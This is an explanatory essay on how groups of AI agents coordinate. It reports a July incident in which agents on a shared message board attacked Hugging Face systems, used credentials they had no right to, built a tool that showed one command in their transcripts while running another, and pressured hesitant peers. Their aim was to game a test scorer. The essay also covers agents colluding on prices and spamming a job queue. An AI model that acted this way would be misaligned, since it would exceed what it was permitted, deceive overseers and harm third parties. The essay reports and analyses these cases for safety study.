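In another case, recruiters approached a poisoned agent that still had a very large budget. It considered whether ending its run now would give up its chance of passing. Others told it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed, reasoning that its chance might already be close to zero. Wijk and colleagues found this attempt late in their investigation and could not determine the outcome.

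### When is it worth volunteering?

Poisoned agents would be the easiest to recruit because they have little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its task, and running a test would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 peers by 0.1 percentage points each. The test then reduces the agent's expected passes by 0.02 and increases its peers' by 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, because it gets none of the benefit. But the test is worth running for an agent that values a peer's success more than about 7% as much as its own (0.02/0.3).

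More generally, let *p* be the agent's own chance of passing, *n* the number of peers and *d* the amount by which the result raises each peer's chance. If the agent values a peer's success at *w* times its own, volunteering is worthwhile when *w* > *p*/(*nd*). With 300 peers and a gain of 0.1 points each, the thresholds are:

| The agent's own chance of passing | Value it must place on a peer's success (own success = 1) |
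|---|---|
| 0% | anything above 0 |
| 2% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 |

An agent that valued every agent's success equally would volunteer whenever its own chance of succeeding was below 30%. To volunteer with a 50% chance, an agent would have to care more about each peer than about itself. An agent that thinks it is bound to fail would volunteer if it cared about others even slightly. The volunteers whose reasoning is known mostly believed they had almost nothing to lose, so the "sacrifices" on the board are weak evidence of how strongly agents cared for one another.

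In its message to KAM1196A, the recruiter played down what a volunteer would lose and played up the benefit. A volunteer had no good way to check the claimed benefit. If the result raised each peer's chance by only 0.01 points, the threshold for the agent with a 2% chance would be 0.67 instead of 0.07.

Agents on the board also protected those that had more to lose. They warned newcomers not to look at the worked-out flag for their own tasks. An agent that was not poisoned asked whether a new tampering method could fake a legitimate success. The agent that had announced the method said yes but advised trying it on something harmless first, because a clean record was more valuable.

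Agent 49903, which had thought of leaving scripts behind to watch the scorer, decided not to take the risk itself. It had prepared a more ambitious script, but estimated that the chance of ruining its own task was more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%. It thought there was a less than 5% chance that what the agents already knew would not be enough, and the script would help only in that case. It deleted the script minutes before submitting its answer. Other agents had by then taken the risk it had suggested, so its decision looks a little like free-riding, although its reasoning is closer to the calculation above. Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents volunteered, or how often poisoned agents agreed compared with the rest, so these cases fit the calculation but do not really test it.

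The volunteers also had the facts wrong. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the worked-out flags, so a poisoned agent was actually in the bottom row of the table, not the top. The tests had no value to its peers, who could have passed with worked-out flags too, so no amount of concern for them would have justified the sacrifice.

### The agents that hesitated

Many agents knew they were exceeding their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Some considered whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

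One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face to reach hidden records, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A different agent found credentials that could have let it reboot or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided against both on ethical grounds, but kept using other credentials it had no right to use.

The refusal is a single case, and nobody knows how common such refusals were. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join the attack. Some may have had scruples, and others may have been busy with their own tasks.

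Other agents could also push a hesitant one to act. OpenAI's summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions covered only its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals they receive from other agents.

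No agent tried to warn a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. So the agents most likely to object may never have seen what the others were doing.

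### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation for the attack is that the agents had a *common interest*. Nearly all of the 100 tagged agents wanted information about the scorer, and what one found could help them all. This explanation predicts that agents will leave when the work stops looking useful, as one of the main coordinators seems to have done when it found no link between Hugging Face and the test. But it cannot explain why an agent would run a test whose result it will never see.

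*Deference to what peers are already doing* could explain why participation rose so fast. Following a crowd can be sensible for an agent with little information, since hundreds of others might know something it doesn't. However, the rise came after one agent had confirmed a working method and posted it, which gave every agent a reason to join regardless of what its peers were doing. Anderson adds that agents may have cited their peers to justify what they were already inclined to do. Agents also did not always defer to their peers. OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board about agents that ignored requests to pause.

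OpenAI points to training, some of which lets models delegate work to other agents that can then communicate with one another. OpenAI believes that agents carried this habit over into settings where they were supposed to work alone, and it found rare cases during training in which agents without communication tools found ways to collaborate. Anderson reports that OpenAI also sees subagent training, which teaches a model to work well under another agent's direction, as an important reason why agents deferred to one another. But only 25 of the 100 tagged agents mentioned an assignment or a share of the work, so explicit orders cannot explain why most of them joined.

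Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has discussed in several podcasts how the company trains models alongside other agents. According to Understanding AI, he said that OpenAI encourages the agents to reach objectives together and that this behaviour is very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from peers disrupted their work, which suggests that capable models do not cooperate well by default. But Brown attributed the change from those earlier models mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, so training alongside other agents may be only part of the cause.

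GPT-5.6 Sol's agents may have been less willing to join the attack than those running OpenAI's research model. A search for agents that had used the board returned 122 transcripts from Sol and 1,074 from the research model, so Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for only about 5% of those in the attack. This is weak evidence that the models' training made the difference, because both percentages are rough and the two models could have had different budgets or reached the board at different times.

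The last possible explanation is a *general disposition to help*. Developers train models to help the people who write to them, and an agent might respond similarly to a message from another agent. Some volunteers described their actions as altruistic, and 21 of the 100 tagged agents spoke of helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. But the help was selective. Agents worried about being unfair to one another while breaking into the systems of a company that had not harmed them. Almost all of them were copies of one model working on similar tasks, so we can infer little from their behaviour about whether they would have helped a stranger.

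### What would tell the causes apart?

A common interest can explain most of the joining in the July evidence. Pure self-interest does not explain the volunteers, unless they were certain that they had nothing to lose and did not care what happened next. A slight concern for their peers, or a habit of obeying them, would be enough to explain why they volunteered.

The same evidence doesn't show whether agents joined out of concern or obedience, because recruiters appealed to both at once. It also doesn't show how much the crowd influenced them and how much the discovery did, since agents learned of both on the same board within a few hours. Training and a disposition to help are compatible explanations, because training may have produced the disposition.

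Controlled experiments could better show why agents join. Researchers could show agents the same discovery and vary how many others appear to be working on it. If deference matters, more agents should join when more others appear to be involved. Researchers could also make the discovery useful to only half of the agents. If agents join out of common interest, the other half should leave, but if they are disposed to help, many of that half should stay. To separate concern from obedience, a recruiter could order some agents to run a test that helps nobody, and only tell others about a test that would help many. The most revealing volunteer would be one with a good chance of passing, because it would have to care a great deal about its peers or be very obedient to volunteer.

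The easiest way to test the role of training is to give the same impossible tasks and the same board to versions of a model from before and after multi-agent training. The reward used in training matters too. Anderson expects that rewarding agents for how much each appears to have contributed would encourage them to free-ride, claim credit falsely and try to hide work from teammates. If he is right, the agents showed no visible free-riding in July because of how OpenAI trained them, and other models may behave differently.

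Anthropic's agents also tried to collaborate without permission in the British government test, but Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, so their behaviour does not show whether subagent training explains the cooperation. He would be less worried if that training explained most of it than if models had learned in general that cooperating helps them succeed.

Outsiders could not run the comparison on the model behind most of the attack. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not query the model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

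## Do groups of agents achieve more than agents working alone?

By 13 July, the agents on OpenAI's message board had still not found the general cheat they wanted. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several intermediate goals that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has published a comparison run with the same agents and tasks but no board.

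A thousand agents will usually outdo one, if only because they use far more computing power. It is more informative to compare a group with the same number of agents working separately, or with one agent given as much computing power as the whole group. Researchers often measure computing power in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 45 agents running on its model Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own computer and the same instructions, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this with its standard method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code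 without hearing from the others.

| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

Per token, the group found about three times as many flaws as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could look anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Excluding those flaws removes about three-quarters of the group's lead, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code. The small remaining lead is hard to interpret because the independent agents' rate is based on only 21 flaws and the group's rate includes tokens it spent on code outside the core directories.

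Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also give to agents working alone. To find out what the forum added, Anthropic would have to let 45 agents search anywhere without the forum. The forum might be useful mainly for stopping agents from all searching the same files, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

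The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, although it used four times as many tokens, so a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods. Agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

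### Building something together

When agents search for flaws, one agent missing a flaw does not stop another from finding the next one. Agents on a large programming project depend much more on one another, because a change to one part of the code can break another part.

To test how well agents cope with this, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that takes effect once someone merges it into the main version. Anthropic tracked the percentage of pull requests that the agents merged and the amount of *code sharing*, roughly how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

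The two oldest models in the test, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a small share of their requests, and the share fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote almost everything in its own files, which left little for others to conflict with. A high merge rate is therefore poor evidence that agents are cooperating. Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, was the only one that merged most of its requests while also working on shared files, though every model shared fairly little code.

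All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic tried telling the agents which teams to form and making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. Anthropic attributes the result to the models' poor taste in games, which extra copies of the same model are unlikely to correct. The smallest groups had ten agents, so the test does not show whether a lone agent would have done better or worse.

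Groups have done better when they could easily check the quality of their work. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a two-week project by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. They ran on Opus 4.6, one of the models that had trouble merging its work in the game test. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, so an agent can test one by compiling existing programs and checking that they work. No similar test can show whether a game is fun. A web browser is somewhere in between, because much of it is testable but it also has to be pleasant to use. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a browser that a group of agents built for Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, as a proof of concept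 that "fell far short of polished software".

### The cost of spreading out the facts

Groups can also make the wrong decision even when any member would choose correctly if it had all the facts. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that the others do not. B has four strengths and is the better choice, but every agent starts with more evidence for A. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

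Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property, which the agents discussed and then voted on. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model and counted how often a majority chose the better option. Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of trials. The other models' groups succeeded in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. When one agent had all the facts and decided alone, nearly every model came close to 100%.

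The models could evidently weigh the facts, so the problem was communicating them. An agent has to recognise that something only it knows could change the decision, and the others have to take that information seriously even though they already agree on something else. Groups of people fail in the same way, according to Anthropic. The practical lesson is to give one agent all the facts if they fit into its context. That isn't always possible, for example when the agents work for different companies that won't share their records.

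Agents can also spend too much effort reaching agreement. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes an October 2026 trial by researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs. They gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to create a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. The penalty for dying was small, but the agents abandoned many of their ambitious plans and became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

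The colony never thrived, but the researchers based their conclusions on a single colony and did not report how one agent, or five, would have done in the same three hours. But they had seen similar bureaucracy when working with coding agents, so it may not be peculiar to Minecraft.

### A hundred agents, arranged in different ways

If a computer can score every attempt at a task, the simplest way to use many agents is to run them separately and keep the best result. A group is worth organising only if it can beat that. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared organised groups with separate agents on 12 tasks, ranging from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and most ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B.

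Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best score was 27% higher on average. The agents in each team shared a forum but had no manager. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried a single team of 100, and the ten smaller teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On two of those four tasks, the large team did worse than the best of the 100 lone agents.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is

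*μ* + *σa*<sub>*N*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Working together raises the mean, while splitting up gives more draws and therefore a better chance of an unusually good one. In one of the tasks, the agents had to classify the points of a network:

| Use of 100 agents | Mean | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best score |
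|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lone agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 |

The small teams get only a tenth as many draws as agents working alone, but their higher mean more than makes up for it. A single team of 100 gets one draw, so its result depends entirely on its mean, which fell on all four tasks as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The model predicted a 12.7% lead for the small teams on the network task, and the measured lead was 17%. It correctly predicted which arrangement would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

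The results are less certain for large teams than for small ones. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size one to five times per task. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, and a better forum might have helped.

Other comparisons are less favourable to groups. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with separate roles did no better than a single agent on simulated household tasks, even when the team could use two to three times as much computation. Both succeeded 73.9% of the time. The group in *Avalon-M1* (2026) did beat a single agent, but much of its lead came from using more tokens. According to *s³* (2026), a single agent given the same number of tokens recovered about three-fifths of the gain.

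The advantage of groups may also shrink as models improve, because a strong agent working alone leaves less room for improvement. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, teams did little better than lone agents on tasks that were easy for the model, but still clearly beat them on tasks that were hard for it.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest effort so far was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof roughly 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer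 can check.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they did most of their work alone between messages. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

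OpenAI's staff did some of the organising. They divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

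It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI's Noam Brown said he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, Understanding AI reports. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and attributed the result mainly to a very powerful model. His estimate is an informed guess because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, according to *Avalon-M1*.

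Brown could be right about the credit even if no single agent would have finished in a reasonable time. Economists describe how well work divides among people with a number λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter. In the usual formula, *N* workers get a job done *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. If λ is 1, ten workers are ten times as fast, and if it is 0, they are no faster than one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people:

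| Agents | Speed compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | Speed compared with one agent, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 630 times |

If these figures applied to the Navier–Stokes effort, a lone agent would have needed between one and six years. This estimate is very rough because Ord's range is for a different model. The table also shows that using more agents to finish sooner takes more total work. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents together do 100 times as much work as one agent would do to finish the same job.

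Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 also suggest that larger groups mostly save time. Understanding AI reports that 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 after two hours, but that the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Going from one agent to 10 produced most of the improvement. A September study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that groups can do more than save time. Its teams scored higher on some tests than lone agents that had plenty of time, and they completed one task that the lone agent never finished.

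### Where numbers help

Adding agents helps most reliably when the work divides into parts that can be done separately. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, a version by 128 agents passed 51%, and one by 1,024 agents passed 55%. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only four percentage points, but it did not make the result worse.

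Dividing the work also helps when a task is too large for one agent to keep track of. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots on two floors. Each agent in the team saw only its own floor, while the lone agent had to handle both. The team met the study's targets in 19 runs and the lone agent in 9. Running six lone agents and keeping the best plan met the targets in 16 runs, so the team's lead over one agent came partly from having more attempts.

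Having more agents can also help when they share their discoveries. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a team of ten on the network task scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1. Both setups ran ten agents for the same time, so the difference must have come from what the team members told one another. They mostly posted what they had tried and what it scored, with tags such as WIN and FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's improved solution within ten minutes. Such copying can also hurt a large team, because the team may settle on one approach before anyone has tried the alternatives.

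Pooling discoveries helps only if they reach the agents that need them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, the teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks tested. The workers could not hear from one another and often had to wait for the manager. This is evidence against sending everything through one agent, but not necessarily against having a leader. Anthropic's game-building groups, which kept their forum, did about equally well with or without a chief executive.

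Finally, a group can learn from experiments that disable the agent running them, such as the July tests of what the scorer did after an agent had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues also report that several agents seem to have crashed their machines or lost the ability to run commands while developing ways to falsify their transcripts. A lone agent's research would have ended there, but other agents continued the work and built a tool that could show one command in the transcript while running another.

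## Can agents act together without planning to?

The teams that outperformed lone agents did so by sharing what they found. But a thousand agents can also do the same thing at the same time without exchanging messages or sharing a goal. Copies of one model may respond similarly to similar situations. Agents may also see what others choose and adjust until they all follow one convention. Putting agents in separate sandboxes can prevent a convention from forming, but copies of one model may still act alike.

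### Eighteen agents with the same idea

In an early version of its game-building test, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". Agents writing short stories with no guidance on the subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

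Similarity between agents did more harm in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a collective action problem in which free-riding is called defecting. Anthropic's agents, which could communicate, all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their total rewards.

Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one per 20,000 requests. This is partly an ordinary collective action problem, since each agent gains by making more requests. The agents' similarity makes it worse, because if one copy thinks of requesting a slot 30 times a second, the rest probably will too.

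Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on Claude, but still to vary less than people would in the same situation.

### When thinking alike helps

Thinking alike helps two friends who lose each other in a railway station, because both will go and wait under the clock. The economist Thomas Schelling called options like the clock *focal points*. They stand out for reasons unrelated to their payoff, so people can choose the same one without arranging to. Thinking alike can also cause problems, as when two strangers meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side.

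*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on games where players had to make matching choices and games where they had to make different ones. Two copies of a model each made one choice without exchanging messages, knowing only that the other player ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 set at a standard game-theory prediction for players who cannot coordinate. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game. Several small open models did well when they had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ, because both copies kept making the same choice. The two commercial models were much better at differing.

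Success in pairs may not carry over to groups. When Sinishaw and colleagues put the small models into teams with three possible actions, most scored below 0 in nearly every game. The researchers left the commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results are weak evidence of how a large group of strong agents would do. Some of the success may also depend on the agents being alike. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Hayler and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

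### Matching prices without a message

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call *Bertrand competition*, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the rest, and prices should fall close to cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

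Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny. They could see those prices on a public listings board, which worked as a shared channel even though it carried no messages. The agents' similarity may also have helped, because a seller that expects its copies to match any price cut has little to gain from making one.

Identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same low price when they compete fiercely. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not report how far the prices were above wholesale. The rise in margins at German petrol stations is better evidence of collusion.

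### Ten errors on average

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance of mishandling the day's work. The company can expect an average of 10 errors a day. How much the daily number varies depends on how strongly the copies tend to make errors at the same time.

Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that any one of them errs, and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two. When *r* is 0, one agent's error says nothing about another's, and when *r* is 1, either all of them err or none does. The variance of the number of errors is

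*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, which gives the part outside the square brackets. Each agent also has *N* − 1 others to err with, and each of those links adds *r* times as much again. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the mean. With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, the mean is 10 in every row of this table:

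| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 1 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 triples the spread, because 1,000 agents form almost 500,000 pairs.

If the copies err independently, the company will see between 4 and 16 errors on most days and hardly ever more than 20. If the standard deviation is 70, a few days must have far more errors than the rest, because the number of errors cannot fall below zero. For example, the correlation would be about 0.5 if something in the work caused half of the copies to err on one day in 50, producing 500 errors that day, and none erred on the other 49.

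The average error rate is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't show which one the company faces. In the second case, a 20-day trial would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors. A company with enough staff to correct 30 errors a day could keep up in the first case but would be overwhelmed in the second. To tell the cases apart, it would have to give many agents the same situation and count how many fail together. The same arithmetic applies whether the error is a slip or a harmful act.

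### How correlated are real errors?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured *r* for four small open models choosing the true answer from two options. The correlation was 0.68 between agents running on the same model and 0.40 between agents running on different ones. A crowd of *N* agents is equivalent to *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.7, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

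Some of this likeness comes from *preference optimisation*, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer graders prefer. In one open model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that all of these figures may be inflated because the questions concerned common misconceptions.

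Mixing models from several companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, according to earlier work cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If this holds outside simulated markets, errors could become rarer but more synchronised as models improve.

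*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates depend on how the analyst expects independent models to behave, and can almost disappear under a different assumption. For example, even models with nothing in common will all get a very hard question wrong. The objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI companies are making their models too similar. It matters less to the company with 1,000 agents, which has 500 errors to deal with whether they came from a shared quirk or from hard tasks that day.

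### A convention that nobody proposes

Agents that differ at first can end up alike if they respond to one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* using the *naming game*, which researchers had already used to study how people agree on words.

The game had 24 agents running on the same model. At each step, a program picked two at random, showed each the same ten letters in random order and had each choose one. If the two chose the same letter, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. An agent could see only the results of its last five meetings. Its instructions described one partner and did not mention a larger group, and agents got no reward for agreement across the whole group.

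Even so, every population ended up using a single letter. Three of the four models did so by about round 15, counting rounds across the whole population. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Agreement spread because agents learned from each meeting. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once a letter has a small lead, an agent is more likely to meet a partner that uses it, and each match on that letter adds to the lead.

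The choice of letter was biased towards M, although the agents had no detectable preference at first. They chose M in 50.8% of first meetings and 48.7% of second meetings, but in 56.3% of third meetings. The model treated the letters differently after certain histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This bias was enough to push whole populations towards M, but testing a single agent on its first choice would not have revealed it.

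### How a minority can overturn a convention

Once a population had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other letter. Ordinary agents remember only their recent meetings, and each failure to match a committed agent makes them more likely to switch. If there are too few committed agents, the population settles into a mixture of the two letters. Above a critical share, ordinary agents also start to meet others that have switched, and the whole population adopts the new letter.

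Experiments with people suggest a critical share of about 25%. Among the AI models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with, since a letter that the model favours is harder to dislodge. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the letter the model favoured less without any committed agents.

When the critical share is low, an operator may be able to correct a group's bad habit by changing only a few agents. An attacker who controls a few agents could change the group's behavior in the same way. The letters in the game were equally good, though, and agents would presumably be harder to move from a convention that served them better than the alternative.

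### What changes as groups grow

In the naming game, larger groups are more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger populations. In a small group, chance early in the game can lead the agents to settle on either word. Chance has less effect as the group grows, and beyond a certain size the agents settle on the same word every time. That size was 2 for one combination of model and word pair, and around 10,000 for another.

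A group of agents can settle on a different word from the one its members prefer individually. Agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet populations of two of the models converged on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". A developer who tests one agent, or even five, may therefore wrongly predict how five hundred will behave.

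De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that size can also prevent agreement. In their simulations, each agent saw a list of all the others' opinions on a question with two equally good answers, and then chose its own. They summarised how strongly agents follow the majority with a number *β*, the majority force. If *m* is the lead of the first opinion, as a fraction of the group, an agent adopts that opinion with probability

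½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 agents out of 100 hold the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. When *β* is 0, the next agent is equally likely to adopt either opinion. When *β* is 1, it adopts the first opinion with a probability of about 60%, the opinion's current share, so the lead does not grow. When *β* is 3, the probability is 77%, so the lead keeps growing.

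For most of the models, *β* fell as the group grew, until agreement became practically impossible. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit for informal groups of people at about 200. All of these models are old, and the more capable ones mostly had higher limits, so the limits for current models may be much higher.

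Increasing the number of agents probably had opposite effects in the two experiments because agents in the naming game saw five past meetings however large the population was, while agents in the other simulations had to read a list that grew with the group.

Agents can also agree when they prefer different outcomes. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) put 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents agreed in 129 of 180 games, and readily gave up their own colour when most of their neighbours had the other one. Across six open models, agents agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, even though some of those games made agreement easier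 by letting agents message the whole network.

In many of its successful games, GPT-5.6 Sol used no messages and relied only on seeing its neighbours' colours. But it never succeeded without messages when the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four. An agent in such a cluster may see that its neighbours all share its colour and so have no reason to change.

### Predicting a crowd from one agent

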